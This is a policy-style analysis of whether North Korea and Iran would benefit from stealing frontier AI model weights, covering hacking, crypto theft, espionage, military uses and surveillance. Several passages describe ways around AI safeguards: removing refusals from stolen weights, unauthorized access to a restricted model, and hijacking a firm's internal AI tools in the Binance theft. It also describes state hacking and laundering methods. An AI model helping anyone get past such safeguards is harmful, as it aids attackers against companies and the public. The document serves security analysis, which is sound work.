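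The developer's safeguards also limit what a hacker can do with an account. The hackers in Anthropic's report used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no hacking with its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and attributes this to safeguards that greatly reduce their ability to do harm. The report covers only the misuse that Anthropic noticed, but it is some evidence that an account doesn't give a hacker the full abilities of the best models.

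Without theft, a state can use a closed model, whose developer monitors its use, or a private model that is a few months behind the frontier. Only stolen weights would give it a model that is both private and at the frontier, so the value they add depends on how many of the state's tasks need both. Sorting ordinary stolen emails needs privacy but probably not the best model. Learning a programming language needs neither. Finding an unknown flaw in a well-defended bank's software may need both.

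Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that few hacking jobs need the strongest model. On this view, no single difficult task holds most hackers back, and they would gain more from private AI agents that help with every stage of an attack. GLM-5.2, which was free to download, was already good enough for that. The main evidence against Saxe is that CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models. The disagreement is partly about which hackers matter. A spy agency that has to get into one particular ministry may need the strongest model, even though a criminal looking for any unprotected company does not.

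### Help from a friendly state

China is the only friendly state that could offer either country a model near the frontier; Russia has no developer close to it. Leading Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, so North Korea and Iran can download these without asking. The Chinese government could also offer unpublished models, which might be somewhat better, but there is no public evidence that it has given one to either state.

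China's help would be more useful for hardware, because the two states lack servers and engineers. A server in China would let them run a free model as easily as a stolen one, so this help doesn't by itself make theft more attractive. It would also make them dependent on China, which could watch how they used the model and withdraw access during a dispute. North Korea's policy of self-reliance is partly meant to avoid such dependence.

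North Korea and Iran may already benefit from China's efforts to copy American models. If distillation helps Chinese companies keep up, as US security agencies allege, some of what those companies learn ends up in models that anyone can download. North Korea then gets part of the benefit of copying Claude or GPT without taking any risk.

### Kimsuky's private models

The most detailed evidence of how a North Korean group chooses its AI comes from an August 2026 study of the hacking group Kimsuky by Genians, a South Korean security company. Kimsuky works under the Reconnaissance General Bureau. A 2020 US government advisory, quoted in Claims Journal, described the group's mission as gathering intelligence around the world.

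Genians spent months tracking the servers that Kimsuky used to control infected computers and analyzing the servers' logs. The hackers had also used these servers to develop malware, manage stolen data and try out AI. Genians attributes the activity to Kimsuky partly because the attack methods match earlier campaigns. The operators also used North Korean spellings, and one computer's manufacturer was listed as "Arirang", a North Korean brand of phones and tablets.

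The logs contained traces of three programs for running language models on one's own computer:

- **Ollama** downloads open-weight models and runs them without an internet connection. The logs included key files that it creates when it first starts, so someone had launched it as well as installed it.
- **GPT4All** does the same and can also answer questions about a user's own documents.
- **Msty** puts local models and commercial services such as ChatGPT and Claude in one window.

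Genians found a document-search database in the GPT4All folder. The program's document search finds passages relevant to a question in a chosen set of files and gives them to the model to use in its answer. Genians takes the database as direct evidence that the hackers tried to connect documents they held to a model. It suggests that the hackers could use the feature to search stolen files, which would fit a group that steals more text than its staff can read. But Genians does not identify the documents or show how often anyone searched them.

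The hackers had also collected software components for building AI agents and for speeding up models with Nvidia chips, along with a free program that turns speech into text. They had saved Korean-language tutorials on some of these tools. Genians found no large training datasets and no fine-tuned models, which are existing models trained further for a special purpose. It concluded that the group was learning to build existing AI into its attacks rather than trying to create its own.

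Kimsuky may want AI it can use privately. Genians points out that a local model sends nothing to an outside company, and Kimsuky probably tried three programs for running local models out of more than curiosity. If the group wants privacy, it might also want a better private model, which stolen weights would provide.

But the same logs show that, at least for small questions, the hackers accepted that an American company might keep a record. They typed a question in Korean about turning off a reporting feature in Microsoft's antivirus software, translated it with Google and pasted the English into ChatGPT. They also used Cursor, a commercial AI programming tool.

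The logs fit better with the view that free models were enough for Kimsuky at the time. Ollama and GPT4All are popular with hobbyists and run mostly small models on ordinary computers. The group had apparently not reached the limits of the best free models, so it could have improved its AI a great deal without stealing anything. Logs of the group running GLM-5.3 and still failing at particular tasks would be much stronger evidence of a reason to steal. The logs also cover only one group, and another part of the Bureau, such as Research Center 227, could have greater needs.

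### Models that nobody can download

Open-weight models cannot replace a closed model that is better than all of them, and ordinary customers cannot buy access to some closed models. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from commercial release when it announced the model on 7 April 2026 (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). It gave selected organizations access through a program called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. A state could not get Mythos Preview by opening a false account, so its weights were more valuable to steal than those of a model on general sale.

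Anthropic now sells models of this class to the public under the name Claude Fable and keeps the Mythos name for versions with fewer safeguards, which are available to organizations that apply and are approved. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, so a thief who took the weights of Fable 5.2 would escape most of the safeguards and gain most of the abilities that Anthropic withholds from the public. For a hacking unit, those abilities may be the largest part of the gain from theft, which would also include a few months' lead over free models.

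Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that restricting such models had become pointless because free ones had caught up. This was premature, since CAISI still found a large gap between GLM-5.2 and the best closed models. Two months later, GLM-5.3 made Uren's argument much stronger for Mythos Preview, but by then newer closed models were further ahead. The argument may eventually hold for each restricted model, several months after its release, but never for the newest one.

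Models that only a laboratory's own staff can use are even further out of reach. Developers test a model before releasing it and may also use it for their own research during that time. Raschka's figures start from a closed model's public release, and he notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a developer kept a model inside the company for two months, a thief who took it at the start would add up to two months to the usual lead. In the Fable 5.2 example, this would roughly double the useful lead in general work. The thief would also have the model before outside defenders did.

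However, a state may be able to use a restricted model without stealing its weights. In April 2026, the month of the announcement, unauthorized people reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview and used it, but they were not reported to have copied its weights. Each organization that a developer shares a model with is another place where access can leak, even if the weights stay secure.

For a state that needs the model for only a few weeks, perhaps for one urgent target, this kind of access might be worth almost as much as the weights. It requires no chips or engineers. But the developer can end it as soon as somebody notices, and may have a record of what the intruders asked, so a state with a long list of targets would prefer its own copy.

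### Iran's exclusion and its blackouts

The major American AI companies do not serve Iran, so Iranians who use ChatGPT or Claude have to hide their location, usually with a VPN (a service that sends their traffic through another country), and risk losing their accounts. A state hacker can put up with this, but a hospital, bank or ministry cannot safely rely on a service that may cut it off at any time.

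Iran's own government makes foreign AI services even less dependable. It shuts off most of the country's access to the global internet during unrest and war, as it did for months in 2026. A VPN or a Chinese AI service could get around the American exclusion, but neither works without a connection abroad. State hackers would probably keep their access during a blackout, but most companies, universities and local offices would not.

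A model on servers inside the country would be more useful to Iran than to most states. North Korea has a similar need at home because few of its people can use the global internet, but many of its hackers and IT workers operate from abroad, where they can use commercial AI services.

Iran's isolation is a strong reason to run AI inside the country but only a weak reason to steal weights, because an openly available model would work just as well without a connection. Iran could download Kimi K3.1 Pro before a blackout, or have someone carry it into the country on a hard drive.

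Exclusion from paid frontier models makes stolen weights somewhat more valuable for ordinary work. A company in Turkey can pay for a frontier model, but an Iranian company cannot openly do so, and the best model it can rely on is an open-weight one several months behind. Stolen weights could close that gap for the whole economy if Iran had enough servers to make the model widely available. But the more people used the model, the harder it would be to hide where it came from. To keep the theft secret, the government would have to limit the model to a small circle, probably the same agencies that can stay online during a blackout.

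## Use in espionage and cryptocurrency theft

Both states already have hackers, so they would probably use a stolen model for hacking first. Public ledgers record most cryptocurrency transfers, so outsiders can add up what North Korea's hackers take and roughly estimate how much more a stolen model might help them take.

### How much North Korea steals

The best figures on North Korea's cryptocurrency theft come from the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a group of 11 countries that tracks the country's evasion of UN sanctions. MSMT's *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) counts at least $1.19 billion stolen in 2024 and $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025, or about $2.8 billion in all. The true total may be higher, because the count leaves out thefts that the member countries could not confidently attribute to North Korea. In January 2026 the US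 State Department added $400 million to the count, bringing the 2025 total to more than $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026).

In October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean group that it also holds responsible for the $1.5 billion theft from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. Kim Yo Jong, the North Korean leader's sister, called the accusation "absurd". *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Ari Redbord of TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, said North Korea had stolen about as much in one evening as in the previous six years.

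These are large sums for North Korea. MSMT estimates that cryptocurrency theft made up about a third of the country's foreign currency revenue in 2024, which implies a total of about $3.6 billion from all sources. The Binance theft was worth almost twice that, although exchanges and investigators quickly froze nearly half of the money.

### The Binance theft

*Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) summarizes Binance's own account, published five days after the theft. In June an engineer who was trying to install an AI coding tool downloaded malicious software instead. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but by then the hackers had learned who else worked on the company's wallet software.

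One of the hackers then posed as a project director and approached another engineer through a genuine job site. According to Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, the engineer interviewed with the "HR representative" and the "CEO" of a fake company. The second interview was by text. In September, the engineer downloaded a test assignment containing malicious code, which Binance's security software missed.

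On 20 October the hackers used the engineer's computer to take over two more. Nine days later they reached the tools that control Binance's wallets. They sent out almost $400 million, then $1.4 billion in bitcoin, and kept going until they had taken $6.34 billion.

Binance lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the hackers' techniques. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*) that the hackers used one of Binance's own AI tools to reach the two extra computers. Segal considered this the only new part of the attack, since the other steps relied on familiar tricks, such as a fake recruiter and reused passwords, and "none of it required a model".

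It is less clear whether the hackers used any AI of their own. Constantin reports that security experts suspect they used it to research targets and deceive employees, but nobody has confirmed this. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said after the theft that AI is "making hacking so much easier now", as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) reports. But he was talking about hacking in general, and he has an interest in blaming AI rather than Binance's security. Segal has an interest too, since Cybore sells a system that detects suspicious activity in video calls, but Segal's claim is easier to check and fits Binance's account well. The hackers may have used AI to save time, but nothing they are known to have done needed a frontier model.

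Hijacking a company's own AI tools is a cheaper alternative to stealing weights. These tools may already have permission to read the company's code and change its systems. An intruder who takes control of one gets those permissions and the use of its model, while the victim pays for the computing.

### Where a stronger model would help

Hackers choose targets mostly by reading. They need to know who works on an exchange's wallets, what software those people use and which of them might want a new job. Much of this information is on professional networking and code-sharing sites, and a free model can collect and sort it, so a better model would add little.

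Language models are also well suited to deceiving targets, because they can write fluent messages in many languages and keep up many conversations at once. *North Korea Has Stolen Nearly $3B in Crypto So Far This Year* (Oramas, 2025) reports MSMT's finding that North Korean hackers already use language models at every stage from phishing to laundering. But a more fluent message does not make the right engineer any more likely to be looking for a job. Binance says it stopped 57 North Korean attempts to get in during 2026, so the hackers' main asset may have been persistence. In other recent attacks, they also seem to have met some targets in person, which a model cannot do.

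Stolen weights would probably help most with finding unknown software flaws, because closed models have a longer lead over freely available ones in hacking than in general work. Yet North Korea's biggest thefts have depended more on deceiving people than on finding such flaws. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) notes that in the thefts from the exchanges Bybit, DMM Bitcoin and WazirX, the hackers first broke into an outside supplier, which took patience and a good understanding of how the companies' software worked together.

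A stolen model could also make it more attractive to steal cryptocurrency by exploiting flaws in code rather than by deceiving people. Many cryptocurrency services run on smart contracts, programs that hold and move money automatically and whose code is often public. A hacker who finds the right flaw in one can take the money. If a stolen model were much better than free ones at finding these flaws, North Korea could search thousands of contracts in a few months. However, defenders can search the same code with the same closed model, and may get access to the model before the hackers do, as they did with Claude Mythos Preview. The hackers would have the most success against services that had not checked their code.

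Once inside a network, hackers have to understand unfamiliar systems, find passwords and avoid setting off alarms. Free models seem to be furthest behind frontier ones on long tasks like this. The Binance hackers took nine days to get from taking over the extra computers to reaching the wallet tools. A better model might have sped this up, but even cutting it to one day would have shortened a campaign of almost five months by only about a week. The bigger benefit might be secrecy, since every day inside a network gives the victim another chance to notice.

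### Laundering the money

Stolen cryptocurrency is of limited use until someone exchanges it for ordinary money. The hackers first move the coins around to hide where they came from, and they already do this very quickly. After the Binance theft, they used about 12,000 wallets and moved funds to a new one every 25 seconds, according to *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026). Tom Robinson of Elliptic, another company that traces cryptocurrency, thought this was probably ordinary automation under human supervision rather than the work of an AI agent.

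It is harder to find people who will take billions of dollars in stolen coins. Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security company DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly hands its coins to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. The launderers then bear the risk that someone freezes the funds. *North Korean Crypto-to-Fiat Activity* (Owen and També, 2026), a study for the British think tank RUSI, likewise found that outsiders sometimes buy the coins at a discount. Channels for cashing out can also close. In December 2025, Cambodia's central bank announced the liquidation of Huione Pay, a local payments company that had received about $35 million linked to the DMM Bitcoin theft.

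MSMT reports that the launderers had cashed out all the funds from the February 2025 Bybit theft by September, about seven months later, which suggests they can handle $200 million a month or slightly more. At that rate, the $3.5 billion or so left unfrozen after the Binance theft would take almost a year and a half to cash out. If the hackers stole more, North Korea would have to wait longer to cash out the extra coins or accept a lower price for them.

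North Korea spends some of its cryptocurrency directly. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) found that North Korean officials had used stablecoins, whose value is tied to an ordinary currency, in deals for military equipment and copper. A better model could help with the paperwork and planning for such deals, but it would not increase the number of sellers willing to break sanctions.

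### The productivity argument

*Lazarus Doesn't Need AGI*, by the security company Recorded Future, makes the most direct argument that better AI would benefit North Korea. (Lazarus is a common name for North Korean hackers, and AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) The paper appeared soon after the news that outsiders had gained access to Mythos Preview. It argues that breaking into an exchange takes a lot of labor at every stage. Before the Bybit theft, for example, the hackers spent months targeting one system administrator at a supplier. If AI agents did part of the work, the same number of hackers could carry out more thefts, and junior hackers could do the work of senior ones. On this view, North Korea needs only "a 20-30% productivity gain in existing operations" and does not have to win the AI race.

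Recorded Future gives no data or calculation to support that figure, and it sells security services, so it benefits when companies worry about North Korean hackers. It also describes cyber theft as North Korea's entire source of foreign currency, but MSMT says cryptocurrency theft provides about a third and arms sales to Russia bring in billions.

A model could plausibly help hackers steal more money, but a gain in productivity might not increase their revenue by the same percentage. If a model does a quarter of the work in a campaign twice as fast, the whole campaign takes only 12.5 percent less time. The hackers would still have to wait for targets to respond and for launderers to sell the coins.

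The argument also supports using AI more strongly than it supports stealing weights. Recorded Future itself says that any model comparable to Mythos would do. If a free model can provide most of the 20 to 30 percent, stolen weights would add only the rest.

### What a few months' lead might earn

The extra money from stolen weights depends on how much more the hackers could steal than they would with the best free model:

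extra revenue = yearly theft × extra yield over open-weight models × months of lead ÷ 12

Suppose the hackers normally steal $2 billion a year, a stolen model lets them take 10 percent more than a free one would, and it stays ahead of free models for 6.5 months, the middle of Epoch AI's estimate for hacking. The extra revenue is then about $108 million. If they normally steal $6.3 billion a year, the amount they took from Binance alone, the extra revenue is about $341 million. The 10 percent is an assumption, and the table shows the results for other percentages.

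| Extra yield over open-weight models | Extra revenue at $2 billion a year | Extra revenue at $6.3 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | $11 million | $34 million |
| 5 percent | $54 million | $171 million |
| 10 percent | $108 million | $341 million |
| 20 percent | $217 million | $683 million |
| 30 percent | $325 million | $1.02 billion |

Doubling any of the three inputs doubles the result, but the extra yield is by far the most uncertain. Estimates of the lead in hacking range from four to seven months. North Korea's yearly thefts have varied by a factor of about five since 2024, but outsiders can count them. Nobody has published a measurement of the extra yield, which could be close to zero or well above 30 percent. An extra yield of 10 percent seems high for thefts like the one from Binance, because a better model would have done little to speed up the slowest stages, but it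 could be far too low for a campaign against smart contracts.

The other inputs are probably too generous. Stealing a model and getting it running takes time, so the useful lead might be 4.5 months rather than 6.5, which would reduce the two main results to $75 million and $236 million. Freezes and launderers' fees would reduce them further.

The formula also treats theft as a steady income, although most of the money comes from a few very large thefts. The Bybit theft accounted for about 70 percent of the 2025 total. It may therefore be more realistic to estimate how much a stolen model would raise the chance of one more such theft. An increase of five percentage points would be worth $75 million on average for a theft the size of Bybit and $315 million for one the size of Binance. Since the Binance campaign took almost five months, the hackers might have time for only one like it before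 free models caught up, though they could work on several targets at once.

### Espionage

Someone has to read what spies steal, and language models are very good at this. A model can translate a ministry's emails, summarize them and pick out the few that an intelligence officer should see. Free models are probably good enough for most ordinary correspondence, and Kimsuky seems to have been experimenting with using them to search documents. A frontier model would be more useful for technical material, where a small misunderstanding can make a document worthless. North Korea steals a lot of this material. MSMT reports that North Korean hackers target defense companies for designs that would help the country's weapons programs, and that a group called TA408 has also attacked aerospace, engineering and pharmaceutical firms.

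A greater ability to find software flaws could also be worth more in espionage than in cryptocurrency theft, because a spy often cannot switch to an easier target. A single flaw could give North Korea access for years, long after free models have caught up with the model that found it. Such access has no market price, so the formula for cryptocurrency theft cannot measure its value.

North Korean spies also have an unusually strong reason to want a private model. According to MSMT, a North Korean group called Konni has mainly targeted Russian officials and others involved in Russian foreign policy since at least 2012. North Korea would be unwise to let a partner it spies on host the AI it uses for spying. However, a free model run on North Korea's own servers would be just as private.

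### Research Center 227

If North Korea obtained a frontier model, one likely place to run it would be Research Center 227, the AI unit that the Reconnaissance General Bureau is reportedly setting up. 38 North describes it as one of several new units near universities such as Kim Chaek University of Technology and Kim Il Sung University. These units seem to combine skills North Koreans have learned abroad with AI development at home. The center could supply the engineers to run a stolen model and adapt it for the Bureau's hackers.

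The public evidence for the center is thin. MSMT also names it, but attributes the information to independent researchers and media reports rather than to its member governments. MSMT's sources include a DTEX report by Barnhart, and 38 North uses Barnhart's unpublished notes elsewhere in its analysis, so the two accounts may rest partly on the same person's research. 38 North gives no figures for the center's staff or computers.

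If the reports are right, the Bureau takes AI seriously enough to have created a special unit for it, but the reports do not show that the unit wants stolen weights. The unit could spend years adapting free models to the Bureau's work, and 38 North points out that North Korea's hackers had many successes before they made much use of AI.

### Iran's hackers

Iran's hackers steal little for revenue, so what they might gain from a stolen model is harder to estimate. The best public evidence is Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict*, which the company's research team, Insikt Group, published in July 2026. The team found that AI had sped up Iran's existing hacking methods without changing them, and that the hackers still relied on phishing, stolen passwords and malware that destroys data.

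The espionage group APT42 used Google's Gemini to write and debug malicious tools. It also gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona that would get the target to reply. In April, Ababil of Minab, a hacking persona that probably belongs to Iran's Ministry of Intelligence, attacked Vyncs, an American vehicle-tracking service. It reportedly used ChatGPT to improve a script that listed and deleted the company's databases.

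Ordinary commercial models were enough for these hackers. Google publicly described APT42's methods in February. Running a stolen model privately would have hidden the group's requests from Google, but so would running a freely downloadable one.

A third case dates from January, when a group that researchers call RedKitten sent activists and human rights organizations malicious spreadsheets disguised as lists of protesters the government had killed. The security company HarfangLab found signs that the hackers had used AI to build the campaign quickly, but concluded that AI had not made up for their haste and lack of technical understanding. HarfangLab saw similarities to a group aligned with the Revolutionary Guard but did not firmly attribute the campaign to it.

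A stronger model might have made up for more of RedKitten's weaknesses, and models have improved a great deal since January. But by late 2026 a group like RedKitten could have downloaded GLM-5.3, a free model that is far better at hacking than any free model available in January.

Iran might gain more from a frontier model in attacks on industrial equipment, which require specialized knowledge. In May, hackers using the persona Cyber Isnaad Front sabotaged an industrial refrigeration system in Israel by programming it to fail. Insikt Group found no direct evidence of AI in the attack, but noted that the hackers had to understand both Windows and the physics of refrigeration. Few hacking units have experts on every kind of machine they might want to damage. A stolen frontier model without its safeguards could supply some of that expertise, and its developer couldn't monitor Iran's requests.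 Nobody has shown publicly how much more a frontier model would help with such attacks than a free one.

Timing would matter more to Iran than to North Korea. The heaviest fighting of 2026 lasted from late February to mid-June, and a newly stolen model might stay ahead in hacking for about that long. Iran would need to have the model running before a war began, because setting up scarce servers during airstrikes could take up most of that time.

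## Use in weapons, propaganda and domestic surveillance

Apart from hacking, a frontier model would be most useful to North Korea and Iran for engineering and office work, such as writing military software, checking designs, translating documents and reading intelligence reports. Stolen weights would not directly provide the military AI that both governments show off, which mostly steers drones and recognizes targets.

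### Why a stolen model cannot fly a drone

In June 2025 Ukrainian air defenses brought down a new version of the Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia uses against Ukraine. According to Recorded Future, it carried a thermal camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for running AI on devices. With these it could identify a target and steer toward it without GPS. The largest Jetson Orin has 64 gigabytes of memory, too little for the hypothetical 2-trillion-parameter model, which takes up 1,120 gigabytes even when compressed. A drone could send its pictures by radio to a server running the model, but the enemy may jam the signal, and a drone diving at a truck cannot wait several seconds for an answer.

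A drone that recognizes targets uses a small vision model trained on pictures of them. A stolen frontier model could help engineers write the training software, label the pictures or find errors in the flight code. They would still need the pictures, the test flights and a factory.

The table compares the main military and state uses. Nobody has measured the gains in the last column, so they are rough judgments.

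| Task | AI it needs | Likely gain over a free model |
|---|---|---|
| Steering drones and recognizing targets | Small vision models | Small and indirect |
| Weapons engineering and military software | Large general model | Moderate, larger on hard problems |
| Translating and sorting intelligence | General model | Small, except for technical documents |
| Planning and logistics | General model and reliable data | Uncertain |
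| Propaganda | General model, image and video generators | Small |
| Recognizing faces | Small vision models | Almost none |
| Reading citizens' messages | Small general model | Small |

Weapons engineering is probably the strongest reason to steal weights, because it can require a model that is private and very capable. A missile designer cannot safely paste control software into ChatGPT, and an open-weight model may fail at a long and difficult design problem. Sanctions increase this need because engineers who cannot buy the right part have to redesign the weapon around another one.

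The case for stealing weights to help with military planning and logistics is weaker. Project Ploughshares' *DeepSeek and the reality check for military AI* notes that Chinese military analysts have claimed DeepSeek's models can already perform many military functions. The claim may be inflated, but DeepSeek publishes its weights, so an army that believes the claim can start using the models without stealing them.

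### Kim Jong Un's drones

Kim Jong Un has repeatedly called for military AI since late 2024, according to state media reports collected in AsiaOne's *North Korea's Kim urges drone dominance, greater military AI use* (2026). In November 2024 he ordered mass production of suicide drones, and in March 2025 he watched tests of versions with AI. He said unmanned equipment and AI "should be top-prioritized" in modernizing the armed forces, according to Sobhan's *Kim Jong Un oversees tests of AI suicide drones* (2025). At another test in September 2025, he praised the Kumsong series of attack drones and ordered rapid development of AI, according to CP24's *North Korea's Kim oversees drone test, orders AI development* (2025).

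These calls may have become orders for the whole military. Daily NK's *From drones to nukes, North Korea pushes AI military modernization plan* reports that in August 2025 the General Staff told every branch to plan manned and unmanned AI-based combat systems. The report relies on one anonymous source.

In February 2026 Kim claimed that a 600-millimeter rocket launcher used AI, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, February 25, 2026* (2026). Days later the ruling party's congress, which sets policy for five years, announced plans for "various AI unmanned attack complexes". In 38 North's *Expert Takes on North Korea’s Ninth Party Congress* (2026), the former American official Vann Van Diepen says this phrase probably covers unmanned aircraft and small tactical drones.

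The biggest display came on 29 October 2026 at what South Korea's government called the North's first exhibition devoted entirely to drones. Kim said high-level AI in unmanned weapons should be a top priority. The military showed a tailless aircraft that analysts took for a stealth drone, and racks of small suicide drones, which suggest an emphasis on cheap mass production. The mock targets resembled South Korean howitzers and American tanks. ABC News' *North Korea's Kim calls for rapid expansion of drone technology* (2026) reports that North Korea did not let independent journalists attend, so outsiders cannot tell how much AI any of these weapons contain.

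Kim clearly wants AI in his weapons, but none of these reports mentions a large language model. Most of what he inspected would use a small vision model or no AI. North Korea can also learn more about drone warfare from Russia than from an American language model. It has sent more than 16,000 personnel to help Russia since October 2024, and South Korean intelligence believes they have gained experience with drones and electronic warfare.

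Kim's speeches could still encourage a theft indirectly, because officials who have to show progress on AI might see a stolen frontier model as an impressive way to do so, even if it did little for the drones. This is an inference from how such orders tend to work, and no public evidence shows an official proposing such a theft.

### Iran's war without advanced AI

Before the 2026 war, Iran claimed that many of its weapons used AI. Between 2023 and early 2025, its officials said this of cruise missiles, a short-range ballistic missile, a guided bomb and an anti-tank missile, among others. In November 2025, Iranian media said the same of the Shahed-161, a "stealth" drone.

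Recorded Future's Insikt Group looked for signs of these systems in the fighting but could not confirm any. No public examination of Iranian drone wreckage between 28 February and 1 June identified AI parts. In its wartime announcements, Iran boasted of hypersonic weapons and large salvos but mentioned AI only as an enemy asset it could attack. This is fairly good evidence that AI made little difference, because Iran had good reason to advertise a success. But wreckage does not always show what software a weapon ran, and an Israeli strike in late March killed Alireza Tangsiri, the naval commander who had made most of the claims about missiles.

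Russia is the most plausible source of AI for Iran's drones. It reportedly sent Iran parts that improve the navigation and targeting of Shahed drones, along with tactical advice. A Ukrainian air force officer said in April that Russia was also using AI to generate new flight plans for its drones. Insikt Group thinks Russia may have shared this method with Iran but found no proof. Iran may also have used satellite images from MizarVision, a Chinese company whose AI labels military sites. If these reports are right, Iran's partners can supply specialized military AI that frontier weights would not contain, some of it already tested in battle.

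Insikt Group concluded that Iran's resilience does not depend on having the most advanced AI. Iran relied on older methods, such as firing missiles and cheap drones in large numbers and disrupting shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. The finding shows that Iran could survive the war without its own frontier model. It is weaker evidence that such a model would have been useless, since there is no sign that Iran had one.

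Since the heaviest fighting, Iran has also mostly needed physical goods. *Preventing Iran's Military Reconstitution*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, cites American estimates that Iran kept 70 percent of its missiles but only 40 percent of its drones. It predicts that Iran will look abroad for machine tools, drone components, marine engines and equipment to clear sunken ships from its ports. A frontier model could help engineers adapt a design to whichever engine they manage to import, but it could not provide the engine. Iran would also have to divide its money and smuggling routes between this equipment and the AI chips needed to run the model.

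### Propaganda

Insikt Group found that AI helped Iran most in propaganda. The best-known examples are videos showing Donald Trump and Benjamin Netanyahu as Lego figures. Explosive Media, the group behind them, says it is independent but has acknowledged that the Iranian government is a customer. It can make a two-minute video in about 24 hours with AI. Iranian diplomats also posted AI-generated memes, and their accounts drew nearly a billion views in 50 days.

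Another campaign used 47 fake accounts to spread AI-generated videos of American military funerals and grieving families. It got more than 40 million views. The security company Cyabra, which studied the campaign, thinks hundreds of the videos came from only two or three prompts.

These view counts show that Iran already had tools good enough to reach a huge audience, but they are weak evidence of any effect on the war because they don't measure how many people changed their minds. The videos and pictures came from image and video generators, which are often separate from the large language models behind chatbots, so a thief who took only a language model's weights might not get a video generator. A better language model could write sharper jokes or more convincing arguments, but the Lego videos seem to have succeeded mainly because they had a good idea and people shared them.

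Privacy is a somewhat better reason to want weights. OpenAI noticed, and could report, that an Iranian network called Storm-2035 was using ChatGPT to write posts in several languages for fake personas. Using a private model would have hidden this work from OpenAI. But Storm-2035 doesn't need a frontier model to write short posts, and Meta could still find the accounts on its own platforms, as it did in early 2026.

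North Korea might use AI to imitate the way South Koreans write and speak. 38 North expects the regime to use AI for propaganda at home and abroad, including messages that match the dialect and political views of their audience. 38 North bases this on North Korea's interests and its use of deepfakes in job interviews, rather than on a known propaganda campaign. Freely available models already write fluently in the South Korean dialect.

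### Monitoring citizens

Iran's best-documented surveillance AI is FindFace, a Russian facial recognition system. Forbidden Stories, a group of investigative journalists, reported that organizations linked to Iran's security services have used it since 2019. Recorded Future says FindFace can also map a person's relationships by tracking who meets whom. Iran has also bought surveillance cameras and internet-monitoring equipment from Chinese companies.

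Insikt Group thinks Iranian authorities very likely used FindFace against the protests that began in December 2025. It found no newly documented kinds of AI surveillance during the crackdown, though an 88-day internet blackout that started in January limited what outsiders could see. Iran could evidently identify and arrest protesters with products it had bought years earlier. Small specialized models handle facial recognition, so stolen frontier weights would add almost nothing to this capability.

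A language model would be more useful for reading. It could summarize informants' reports, search transcripts of phone calls or flag messages that criticize the government in indirect language. Doing this for a whole population would take a lot of hardware. If each of Iran's roughly 90 million people sent and received 1,000 tokens of messages per day, reading all 90 billion tokens would keep about 260 B300 chips busy around the clock, at the speeds SemiAnalysis measured for Kimi K3. That is 33 servers, almost as many as Iran's entire 2025 AI budget would buy at the top Shenzhen price. The same work would take about 15,000 H200s. A system that could wait longer for each answer would need fewer chips.

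A security agency would therefore probably use a small, free model to read everything and a larger one only for messages that looked suspicious. It would also have to get the messages, and many Iranians use encrypted foreign apps. A language model does not break encryption.

North Korea has fewer digital messages to read because most of its people cannot use the global internet, and the government relies heavily on neighborhood informants. 38 North expects the government to add facial recognition and automatic tracking of people to its existing surveillance. North Korean scientists already publish research on both, and a frontier language model would contribute little to either.

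### Weapons of mass destruction

Developers and governments worry that AI could help people make biological or chemical weapons. Stolen weights would increase that risk because a thief can stop the model from refusing requests. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models after testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also warned that AI could give malicious people new ways to make dangerous pathogens. RAND researchers are similarly concerned about AI techniques that could lower the barriers for non-experts.

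Most of these warnings are about novices. North Korea and Iran already employ specialists and have spent decades on their weapons programs, so an explanation of the basics would help them much less. North Korea has nuclear weapons and missiles to carry them. According to Van Diepen, the 2026 party congress called for more warheads and faster deployment of already developed missiles. Both goals depend mainly on materials and factories. Iran's nuclear program is harder to judge because much of it is underground and the damage from the war is unclear. But its main obstacles are also physical and political, and a model can't supply enriched material or protect a site from airstrikes.

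A frontier model might still save specialists time, and the benefit could grow as models improve at original scientific work. Some developers' safety policies therefore set a higher threshold for models that could help experts create new kinds of weapons. For North Korea and Iran, though, help with weapons of mass destruction seems a weaker motive for theft than the public warnings might suggest. The danger from novices would grow if either state passed the weights on.

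### Whether weights would build a domestic AI industry

Both governments want their own AI industry and might see a stolen model as a faster way to build one. North Korea's plan for 2026 to 2030 emphasizes AI and information technology, according to a United Nations summary, and Iran adopted a national strategy to reduce its dependence on foreign technology.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), explains why it would be a poor one. The report distinguishes weights from algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Weights let a thief use one model immediately, while insights help their owner build a series of models.

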